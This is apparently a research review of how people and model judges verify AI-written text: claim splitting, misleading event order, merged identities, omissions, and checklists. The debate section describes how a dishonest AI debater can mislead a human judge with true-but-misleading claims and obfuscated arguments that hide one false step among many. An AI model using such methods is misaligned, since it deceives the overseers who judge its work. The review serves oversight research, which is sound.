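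Jain and colleagues had one group of raters check sentences without help, while nine other groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different selections from the model's work. The researchers focused on 280 sentences on which the model was unsure and only 60.5% accurate. Raters without help got 67.3% right. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations got 73.3% right, and no other form of help significantly improved overall accuracy.

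Quotations helped when the model's verdict, which these raters could not see, was correct. Accuracy on those sentences was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, so they did not lower accuracy. The quotations could still be useful after the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because a rater could compare 40 milligrams with 58.8 herself.

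The full claim-by-claim analysis, with explanations and verdicts, raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right but lowered it significantly when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues show the second figure only in a chart, but we can estimate it from the others. If overall accuracy was 69.8% and the model was right on 60.5% of sentences, accuracy on the rest was

(0.698 − 0.605 × 0.86) / 0.395 ≈ 0.45

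People without help correctly judged 61.5% of those sentences. Raters could check the split into claims and were warned several times that the analysis might be misleading, but many still followed it and answered wrongly. Offering them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate did not reduce this over-reliance.

The verdicts probably caused much of the drop in accuracy. Raters who saw no verdicts were not significantly less accurate than unaided people when the model was wrong. But an overall verdict shown without explanations or a confidence score did not significantly reduce accuracy either, so the combination seems to matter. No group received only a list of claims to check themselves, which would have tested splitting most directly.

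*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) examined a related form of help, in which people verified complex claims by following steps a model wrote. In three of the ten tasks, one or two of the intermediate steps were wrong. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, showing the steps can reduce blind over-reliance but may make people too reluctant to trust the model when it is right.

### Passages or explanations?

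Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared quotations and explanations more directly. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of these answers were wrong, though plausible. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false answer described a 70% drop in predator sightings.

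One group checked the answers against the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they differed greatly in how many wrong answers they caught.

We can estimate the detection rates from accuracy and acceptance, the share of answers that people marked as correct. Correct answers that people accept add equally to both figures. Wrong answers add to accuracy if people detect them and to acceptance if they don't. With 30% of answers wrong, the detection rate is therefore

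d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation. Times are for correct judgements only.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Acceptance | Wrong answers detected | False alarms on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
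| Model explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

People given explanations were the fastest but missed about 59% of the wrong answers, and they were as confident in their judgements as the other groups. People given passages took 28% less time than those given the whole article and caught at least as many errors, but they raised more false alarms.

Much of the difference seems to come from how willing people were to object. A standard measure, d′ ("d-prime"), combines the detection and false-alarm rates to estimate how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how suspicious they are in general. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 2.0 for the whole article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. The explanations apparently made people much readier to accept an answer but only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That readiness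 is still a serious problem in a reviewer whose job is to find errors.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. An AI that did this honestly would probably mislead people less often.

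For short facts, such as a location, the form of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. Such answers have several parts, and three paragraphs or a short explanation may not contain enough to check every part.

Passages and explanations saved time here because raters read them instead of the article. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters could still do their own research, and every form of help slowed them down, with search results alone slowing them the most.

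Help also became less useful as raters gained practice. Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, many of whom now had more fact-checking experience. Accuracy without help on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and the selected quotations no longer produced a significant improvement. Showing the model's full analysis, with its verdicts and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

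## Errors that no single claim contains

The aids that Jain et al. and Irons et al. tested were all meant to help people decide whether a particular statement was true. But a text can mislead readers even when every statement in it is true, and a reviewer who checks such a text one statement at a time will find no errors.

### True statements in a misleading order

Suppose a patient's record gives four events in this order: "Ms Reed developed a rash. She phoned her clinic. A doctor prescribed an antihistamine. She took the first tablet that evening." An AI summary reads: "A doctor prescribed Ms Reed an antihistamine. She took the first tablet that evening. She developed a rash. She phoned her clinic."

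Most people who read this invented summary will conclude that the tablet caused the rash, when the patient took it to treat the rash. Another doctor might then record an allergy that she doesn't have. All four claims match the record, so the summary's factual precision is 100%. The reviewer misses the error because the order of events is not on her list of claims. A splitter that preserves logical links, like the one Magomere and colleagues trained, would not help, because the summary doesn't state any link between the tablet and the rash.

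Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether model judges notice when a text presents events in a misleading order. Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 instances, each built from a summary of a book or a television episode. For each summary, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the events in chronological order. An algorithm shuffled the list, and the model then wrote a new version by adding the events one at a time, as if each happened next. In one altered story, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, although in the original the violence came first.

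Each summary has four altered versions, which differ in the share of event pairs that are out of order: 80% to 90% in the easy version, 55% to 65% in the medium one, 30% to 40% in the hard one and 5% to 15% in the extreme one. The extreme version should be the hardest to catch because it stays closest to the true order. In a story with five events, swapping two neighbouring events puts only one of the ten pairs out of order.

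A judge that detects the distortion should score the true summary higher than the altered one. Zheng and colleagues measured this with AUC-ROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen true summary a higher score than a randomly chosen altered one, with ties counting as half. They report it as a percentage, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect judge scores 100. All three methods in the table used gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

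| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (separate claims) | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| Holistic judgement | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore (separate claims and their order) | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance at telling true summaries from altered ones, because it gave both high scores. The same model did better when it read each summary whole, but it would still rank an altered summary above a true one in more than a third of comparisons.

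Some of that advantage may come from differences in wording rather than in the order of events. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with its source and ignores their order, averaged 53.96. The altered summaries must therefore have differed slightly in wording too, probably because gpt-4o-mini had rewritten them. But ROUGE-1 scored about the same at all four levels, while the holistic judge did worse as the changes became smaller. This suggests the holistic judge was responding at least partly to the order.

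### Adding a check on the order

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to keep separate claims without losing the order. A model sorts the claims into events, such as "she phoned her clinic", and descriptions that don't depend on time, such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks each claim against the source. It then takes the events that passed and compares their order in the source with their order in the text. The score is

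α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, E is the share of events that the source supports, and D is the share of descriptions that it supports. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are out of order.

The summary of Ms Reed's record contains four events and no descriptions, so α is 1. The source supports every event, so E is also 1. Four of the six pairs of events are out of order, because the prescription and the tablet both come before the rash and the phone call. O is therefore 1 − 4/6, and the DoveScore is 0.33, compared with 1 for factual precision.

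The formula can still understate a serious error. If the summary also included four correct descriptions, such as the patient's age and blood type, α would fall to 0.5 and the score would rise to 0.67, although the false impression would be the same. In a story with ten events, swapping two adjacent events changes the order of only one of the 45 pairs, so O stays at 0.98 even if the swap reverses cause and effect. This may be why DoveScore did slightly worse than the holistic judge on the extreme versions.

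DoveScore's average was 14.8 points higher than FActScore's but only about one point higher than the holistic judge's. Checking the order of events made up for what was lost by splitting the text into claims, but added little beyond that. However, the order check can show a reviewer which events are in the wrong order, while a reviewer given only a low overall rating has to find them herself.

These results come from models that are now well behind the best. Besides gpt-4o-mini, Zheng and colleagues tried open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and none scored higher as a holistic judge. The results also don't show how often people would detect these errors. Two annotators, one of them an author, examined 200 of the altered summaries and found that 96% to 100%, depending on the level, had changed the meaning of the original. But they were checking the quality of the benchmark and knew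 what to look for. A reviewer who receives only the source and one summary has a harder task, especially since the sources average 4,200 words.

### Two people in one biography

Claims that are each true can also be false together when they concern different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first belongs to a swimmer and the second to a man known for American football. The biography has a FActScore of 100% even though it describes someone who never existed.

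To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave five models short Wikipedia passages about people with each name and asked for a biography. Many of the biographies combined facts about different people without any sign of it. For instance, one biography of the explorer John Hemming included another man's school and a third man's physics degree.

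Their fix, D-FActScore, groups the claims before checking them. Claims go into the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they describe the same person. The checker then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks all the group's claims against only that page. The swimmer's page supports Hanley's birth in 1936 but not his death in 1970, so one of the two dates must fail the check.

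Three human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models. They first read each biography in full to decide how many people it seemed to describe, then checked its claims.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
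| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Checking claims separately missed errors in about 16% of Llama's claims. It also ranked the models wrongly, since Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower once the annotators grouped the claims. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at telling different people apart.

The study deliberately used ambiguous names, so such errors would be rarer in ordinary use. The annotators also had the pages of everyone who shared the name and had to match each biography to one of them. The figures show how many errors checking claims separately can miss, but not how many a reviewer would notice without those pages and the matching task.

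In an automatic version, GPT-3.5 grouped the claims and ChatGPT checked them. Grouping lowered Llama's score by 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 when people did the work. The automatic version was almost as good as people at counting how many individuals a biography seemed to describe, so most of the gap probably came from matching pages or checking claims.

### Keeping the context while splitting

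Grouping works when the missing context is a person's identity, but claims can also depend on a date, a place or a condition. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a splitter reduces this to the claim that France has 64.5 million people, a checker may reject it because another source counts the overseas departments. If the splitter keeps the sentence as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false, and the verdict doesn't show that the rest is right.

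TriQua instead extracts a core statement (subject, relation and object) and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate labels called qualifiers. The model judge receives the statement and qualifiers together but can reject each one individually. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two out of three and the judge marks the year as the error.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study. With Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, as the judge, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points. The average difference was 9.0 points for VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside the claim, and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses only three-part statements. TriQua had the smallest error with all five judges, but the margin was always small.

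On short, difficult claims that came with evidence, TriQua usually did better than other methods of splitting claims, but none did as well as checking the claim whole. With Qwen3.5-397B, the F1 was 86.2 for whole claims and 85.9 for TriQua. With a smaller model from the same family, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. TriQua rejected a claim if any part failed, so it rejected too many true ones. Liu and colleagues point out that providing the evidence favoured whole checking, since splitting might help more when the judge has to search for it.

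TriQua's qualifiers can also record causes and sequences, but only if the text expresses them. It would presumably extract the four events in Ms Reed's summary correctly but add no qualifier indicating that their order was wrong.

A more general remedy is to ask a separate question about the whole. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, met the same difficulty in 2020 while testing a proposal called AI safety via debate. In each debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person decides which is better. The debaters break their arguments into claims and pick one to examine more closely, repeating this until they reach something simple enough for the person to judge. A dishonest debater could create a false impression using only true claims, leaving the opponent no false claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano therefore also asked, in each round, which answer was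 better given all the claims made in it. In Ms Reed's case, the equivalent would be asking whether the summary leaves the same impression as the record.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that reach a conclusion both debaters know is false, though neither can say which step is wrong. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge cannot easily tell whether an argument is flawed.

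Their formal example shows how to build such an argument. Suppose the debater is arguing for a false statement, F. The debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, the second claim is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each claim with two more in the same way, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims. Each has a better than 99% chance of being true, and the argument's factual precision is 99.2%, but the argument is certainly wrong. A reviewer who checks ten claims at random has only an 8% chance of examining the false one.

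Most long arguments are not built to deceive, but small doubts about each step still add up. If an argument has 100 steps, each is 99% likely to be right, and mistakes occur independently, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, a reviewer could reasonably accept each step and still be wrong to accept the conclusion. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, she would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem with honest arguments. They wrote out two, and each had about 30 steps when less than half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the right answer, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

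Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems, such as one involving icebergs, with people as both the debaters and the judge. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to formal logic, but they give no detection rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

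They conclude that a reviewer can trust an argument if it is either short enough that she would find a mistake by checking steps at random, or robust enough that only many mistakes could overturn its conclusion.

### Making the arguer find the reviewer's mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change who has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low. It splits that claim further, and the process repeats until a person can judge the result.

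If the prover has hidden one false claim among five and neither system knows which, the estimator can give each an 80% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If the prover hides another error in the same way, the next round's estimate is off by only about four percentage points. The prover's reward depends on the size of the errors it identifies, so it gains very little even if the estimator never finds the false claim. Code reviewers do something similar when they suspect a bug they can't locate and ask the programmer for tests that show the code works.

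Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number ρ. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that depends on all 100 of its steps is far less stable. If each step is wrong 1% of the time and no two mistakes ever coincide, one step is always wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks rapidly as ρ grows, and the protocol may reject a correct but unstable argument. Instability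 doesn't help a false argument, though, because the estimator can still win on average with only somewhat more computing power than the prover.

That extra computing power is modest only if the prover makes few claims at a time, because the largest term in the proven limit grows eightfold with each additional claim. The guarantees also apply to average results over many debates, which matter for training AI systems, but don't ensure that any particular verdict is right. Three of the researchers later corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability. Barnes praised the technical work in a 2025 comment, but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that rely on splitting.

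The result is theoretical and assumes that the person judges the final claim correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors for future work, so their protocol does not protect against a person overlooking a mistake in a simple claim, as most people do when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark.

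## Incomplete answers: whether to split the answer or the reference

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a mouldy shower with bleach and gets this reply: "Dilute the bleach with cold water. Leave it on the tiles for ten minutes, then rinse it off." Suppose also that the reviewer's reference is a cleaning guide that gives the same three instructions but also says to open a window and never to mix bleach with other cleaners, because acidic ones make it give off chlorine gas.

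If the reviewer splits the answer, as FActScore does, she gets three claims and finds all of them in the guide. Nothing on her list concerns chlorine gas, so checking the list more carefully would not help. If she splits the guide instead, she gets five points to look for in the answer, and the missing warning becomes an item that she has to mark as present or absent. With A as the set of claims in the answer and R as the set of points in the reference, the two scores are

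precision = |A ∩ R| / |A| = 3/3 = 100%

completeness = |A ∩ R| / |R| = 3/5 = 60%

Researchers often call completeness "recall". Splitting the reference has the opposite weakness, since checking the five items would not reveal an added falsehood, such as a claim that bleach dissolves limescale. Like factual precision, completeness gives every point equal weight, so an answer that omits only the chlorine warning gets 80%, the same as one that omits only the open window.

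### Four instructions for the same judge

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested both kinds of splitting on model judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that was correct as far as it went but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The judges worked under four sets of instructions:

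- Split the answer: list the candidate's claims and look for each one in the reference.
- Judge whole: apply a rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style, without listing claims.
- Split the reference: list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Split both: make and check both lists.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two candidate answers, making 400 judgements per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference, labelled supported. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the other was a wrong answer, labelled unsupported. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. For these two datasets, the other candidate contained only the first half of the answers and was labelled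 partially supported.

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than judging it whole, depending on the model. A judge that accepted everything would have scored 50%, since half the candidates were exact copies. When they split the answer, Gemini Flash Lite scored only 55% and GPT-4.1 only 56.5%. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the answer whole.

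Almost all of the difference came from the incomplete answers. The table shows how many of these each judge recognised as partially supported.

| Judge | Split the answer | Judge whole | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
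| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 52.0% |

Splitting the reference produced few false alarms here. The judges still accepted at least 99% of the exact copies, although exact copies are about the easiest answers to judge.

One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 and added that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gave only the first date. Opus 4.6 rated it supported when it split the answer into claims, but partially supported when it split the reference or judged the answer whole.

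On QAMPARI, judging answers whole was at least 99% accurate, so splitting the reference could barely improve on it. Splitting the answer was 1.75 to 7 points less accurate. Half-length lists may be easier to spot than missing details in a paragraph.

The order reversed on TruthfulQA, where splitting the answer was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than judging it whole, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong verdict on 22 of the 200 misconceptions when it judged the answer whole and on 10 when it split the answer. In one example, the answer was that you have to drive on the right, but according to the reference, it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 called the answer partially supported when judging it whole, apparently giving it some credit for being true in many places. When Opus split the answer, it had only one claim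 to judge, and it rejected that claim.

Zhang suggests that checking an answer claim by claim helps a judge notice contradictions but gives it no list to check for omissions. This is a hypothesis, because the instructions differed in other ways besides whether they asked the judge to split the answer.

### The price in tokens

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. On ASQA, splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging whole. Splitting the answer used 65 to 81 more tokens per judgement than judging whole, and was less accurate. On TruthfulQA, where the answers were short, splitting the answer used slightly fewer tokens than judging whole.

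Splitting the reference took GPT-4.1 about 570 extra tokens for each additional incomplete answer it recognised, slightly more than a single judgement. It used an average of 526 tokens per judgement when it split the reference and 410 when it judged whole. Over 400 judgements, it used about 46,500 more tokens when splitting and recognised 81 more incomplete answers. The same calculation gives about 850 tokens for Gemini Flash Lite and 1,100 for Opus 4.6, which missed fewer omissions to begin with. Half of these answers were incomplete, and if only one in twenty were, recognising each additional one would take ten times as many extra tokens.

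Splitting both the answer and the reference was not worth the extra tokens. On ASQA, it used 71% to 74% more tokens than judging whole and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. On QAMPARI, it used more than twice as many tokens as judging whole, with no gain in accuracy.

### Which omissions count as errors?

The person who asked about the bridge might have been satisfied with one date. Zhang's labels counted the answer as incomplete because a complete answer had to include everything in the reference, even details the question didn't call for. An ASQA answer could be entirely correct and still be labeled "partially supported". Splitting the reference amounts to the same test that produced the labels, so it was almost bound to do well.

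Zhang also labelled 60 of the candidates by hand, 20 from each dataset, for whether they were factually correct given the question and the reference. These labels matched the original ones in 51 cases. The other nine were all ASQA answers originally labelled partial that Zhang labelled supported. The next table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were right, first by the original labels and then by Zhang's.

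| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Judge whole | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Split the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

Under Zhang's labels, splitting the answer came first with every judge and splitting the reference came last. But splitting the answer beat judging it whole by only one or two answers. One person did all the labelling, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, so we can't conclude that people in general prefer one method. The reversal does show how much the ranking depends on what counts as an error.

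Neither set of labels is obviously right. One of the nine disputed answers gave what the question asked for, the date on which enough states had ratified the 13th Amendment. It left out when Congress passed the amendment and how many states had ratified it by the end of February 1865, but calling it incomplete for that seems harsh. Another question asked when Fortnite would come out on Android. The candidate answer gave the date for Samsung phones but left out the general release two months later, so anyone with another phone would still not know when they could play. Zhang accepted both answers. A reviewer would need to decide which points matter before using the reference as a checklist, and the bleach guide's warning about chlorine would surely be one of them.

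The problem is worse when a model writes its answers freely. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions, and the judges assessed the answers in full and in shortened versions. The judges accepted 19% to 36% of the full answers when they split the reference, compared with 30% to 74% when they judged each answer whole. Nobody had checked whether the full answers covered the reference, so many of these rejections may have been correct. The shortened versions were unreliable too, since a quarter of them were the full answer with an extra full stop. The test therefore can't show which method is better, but it suggests that a reviewer who insists on every point in a detailed reference will reject most ordinary answers.

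### Did the form make the difference?

The instructions for judging the answer whole listed completeness as something to check, but those for splitting the answer did not. Zhang tried a splitting version that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", but mentioning completeness was evidently not enough. On a sample of 50 ASQA judgements, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% with that version, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the whole-answer instructions.

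A further test suggests that the form the judge filled in explains much of the difference. The form for judging whole had a field for unsupported or missing points, while the form for splitting the answer had fields for the answer's claims but none for anything missing. When Zhang combined the whole-answer instructions with the claim-listing form, accuracy on the same 50 judgements fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. Splitting the answer scored 78% and 58%. Most of the advantage of judging whole therefore disappeared when the form had no place for missing points, even though the rubric still named completeness. The falls amount to only four or five judgements for each model, but they suggest that adding a "What is missing?" line could be an easy way to improve any claim-by-claim form.

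The form in all four designs asked for the verdict before the lists. Language models write from beginning to end, and 79% of the outputs that Zhang checked for the first two designs contained nothing outside the form. Unless a model reasoned privately beforehand, it usually gave its verdict before writing down any claims. The experiment therefore shows how telling a judge to make a list affects its verdict, but it is weaker evidence about verdicts based on a finished list. This order may also help explain why splitting both the answer and the reference did worse than splitting only the reference, though Zhang did not test a different order.

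### Checklists and sub-questions on other tasks

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) tested splitting on broader judgements of quality, not just omissions. Model judges chose the better of two answers, either in one overall decision or by voting on a series of sub-questions drawn from the judge's own earlier mistakes. On 1,000 pairs of answers covering chat, safety and reasoning, none of the three judges did better with sub-questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 94.5% of the time with an overall decision and 93.3% with sub-questions, a difference that could be chance. The two weaker judges did significantly worse with sub-questions, falling from 88.0% to 82.0% and from 69.8% to 66.3%.

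These figures exclude pairs where the sub-questions produced a tie, which happened in 21% of cases for the weakest judge. Asking ten sub-questions on each topic took about 282 model calls per pair, compared with one for the overall decision. The best judge needed only two sub-questions per topic, which would still take more than 50 calls per pair if the number of calls falls in proportion.

Hu and colleagues found that splitting claims helped a weak judge and hurt stronger ones, but here splitting hurt the weaker judges more. The weakest judge did no better with sub-questions generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so poorly written sub-questions were not the reason in its case. It apparently could not answer even good questions reliably.

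Accuracy also rose in some areas and fell in others, which the averages don't show. With explicit questions about safety, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5% on one set of requests that a chatbot should refuse, but fell by more than a quarter on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Because the questions made the judge look for danger, it wrongly found danger in the harmless cases.

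Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, asked when checklists are worth using. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, and eight models used them to judge answers. The researchers compared using no checklist, one every time, and one only when a judge's repeated verdicts on the same answer disagreed.

When the task was to choose the better of two answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Using the checklist selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist. When the task was to score one answer from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination. No way of writing the checklist was consistently best.

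Many checklist items that did little to improve the judges' agreement with human scores still resembled criteria that people had written. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human scores were inconsistent. The experts scored answers from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. If an expert missed an omission and scored the answer highly, a checklist that caught the omission would look less accurate.

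Some earlier studies report large gains from splitting, such as improvements of up to 39.6% in *DnA-Eval* (2025). Part of such a gain can come from the rule that combines the verdicts. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), scoring answers by the share of checklist questions answered "yes" was less accurate for coherence than the baseline prompt. Letting a trained model combine the checklist answers gave the smallest error on every quality tested. *HD-Eval* (2024) also trained its method on half of each human-rated dataset and tested it on the other half. To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers would have to let a judge that scores whole answers learn from the same ratings.

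### Legal answers with a list of requirements

The clearest recent success for splitting comes from Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, a study by the information company Thomson Reuters. Their method, DeCE, splits both the answer and the reference. They tried it on 224 questions about US law, for which attorneys had written reference answers that separated required information from merely helpful information. A model judge checks the answer's claims against the whole reference to get the precision P. It then turns the required part into a list of criteria and checks how many the answer meets, which gives the completeness R. The final score combines them as

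F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This formula puts more weight on completeness. The bleach answer, with P = 1 and R = 0.6, scores 0.65. If the figures were reversed, so that the answer covered everything but the reference supported only 60% of its claims, it would score 0.88. That weighting may suit legal research, where a correct answer can cite cases that the reference doesn't mention. It would be a poor choice where a false claim is as dangerous as a missing one.

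DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those of legal experts, where 1 would be perfect. A model judge that gave one overall score reached 0.35. But RAGChecker, another method that splits both the answer and the reference, reached only 0.38, so splitting alone can't explain DeCE's success. Yu and colleagues point out that RAGChecker treats all claims alike, while DeCE distinguishes what the law requires from supporting material. Zhang's ASQA labels lacked this distinction. It was also unavailable to the judges in *SESSE* and in Furuhashi and colleagues' study, whose questions did not come from an expert's answer to the particular task.

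The comparison also favoured DeCE because the experts scored answers in the same format as DeCE, marking which criteria each answer met and how accurate it was. An overall score would probably have matched the experts' scores less well, even if it had reflected the quality of the answers equally well. The researchers emphasised completeness partly because DeCE agreed with the experts better on completeness (0.80) than on precision (0.69). Only one expert marked each answer, so nobody knows how closely two experts would have agreed.

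Separate scores did reveal unsupported content that was not apparent from an overall grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average grade from the overall judge, 3.56 out of 4. Under DeCE, its median completeness was close to 100% but its median precision was about 42%, so more than half the content of a typical answer had no support in the reference. Some of that content may have been correct law that the attorneys had not included, but a reviewer would still want to check it, and she would not know to do so from the high grade alone.

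### What a person would need

None of these experiments measured how many omissions people find. A person can use her own knowledge to notice a missing warning even when her list of claims has no item for it. For example, a cleaner checking the claim about diluting bleach might think of chlorine gas. Zhang's percentages don show how often that happens, and measuring it would take experiments with people. Knowing the subject is evidently not enough, since clinicians in the CARE study, working without flags, found only about half of the omissions in medical summaries.

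A list of required points should help a reviewer most with omissions she would otherwise never think of. It should help less when she can't tell whether the answer meets a requirement, as with the residents checking target coverage.

Token counts also leave out the time someone spends writing the reference. Yu and colleagues say that a legal expert can need about 45 minutes to evaluate one answer thoroughly, and that preparing or evaluating one example often takes up to an hour. If a reference takes an hour to write, it adds 12 minutes per answer when reviewers use it for answers from five AI systems, and the full hour when they use it for only one answer.

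A model can do part of this work once the reference exists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the attorneys' required information into 979 criteria, about four per question. Experts changed 12% of them, discarded 0.7% and added 2% to cover points the model had missed.

Someone reviewing a chatbot's answer to a new question usually has no reference. She can still list what a good answer must contain before she reads the chatbot's, so that it doesn't influence her view of what matters. But her list will omit whatever she doesn't think of, and it may make her too confident, as happened with the medical students whose list lacked the right diagnosis.

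## Checklists in aviation and surgery

Checklists in cockpits and operating theatres make trained people stop at a fixed moment and confirm that nobody has left out a known step. They are easier to write than a list of what a chatbot's answer must contain, because pilots and surgical teams follow procedures whose steps everyone knows in advance, while a reviewer listing what the answer needs has to guess what matters.

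### Reading first or acting first

Degani and Wiener (1990) watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines for their NASA report, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. The report describes two ways of using a cockpit checklist. With a "do-list", one pilot reads out an item, the other carries it out and announces the result, and they move on to the next. With the "challenge-response" method, the pilots first set the controls from memory. One of them then reads out each critical item, both check it, and the other states how it is set.

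With challenge-response, the crew checks each setting a second time, and two pilots take part in the check. A do-list also involves two pilots but has no second check, so if an interruption makes the crew lose their place and skip a line, they never take that action and nothing later prompts them to notice. Most airlines therefore preferred challenge-response or a mixture of the two methods.

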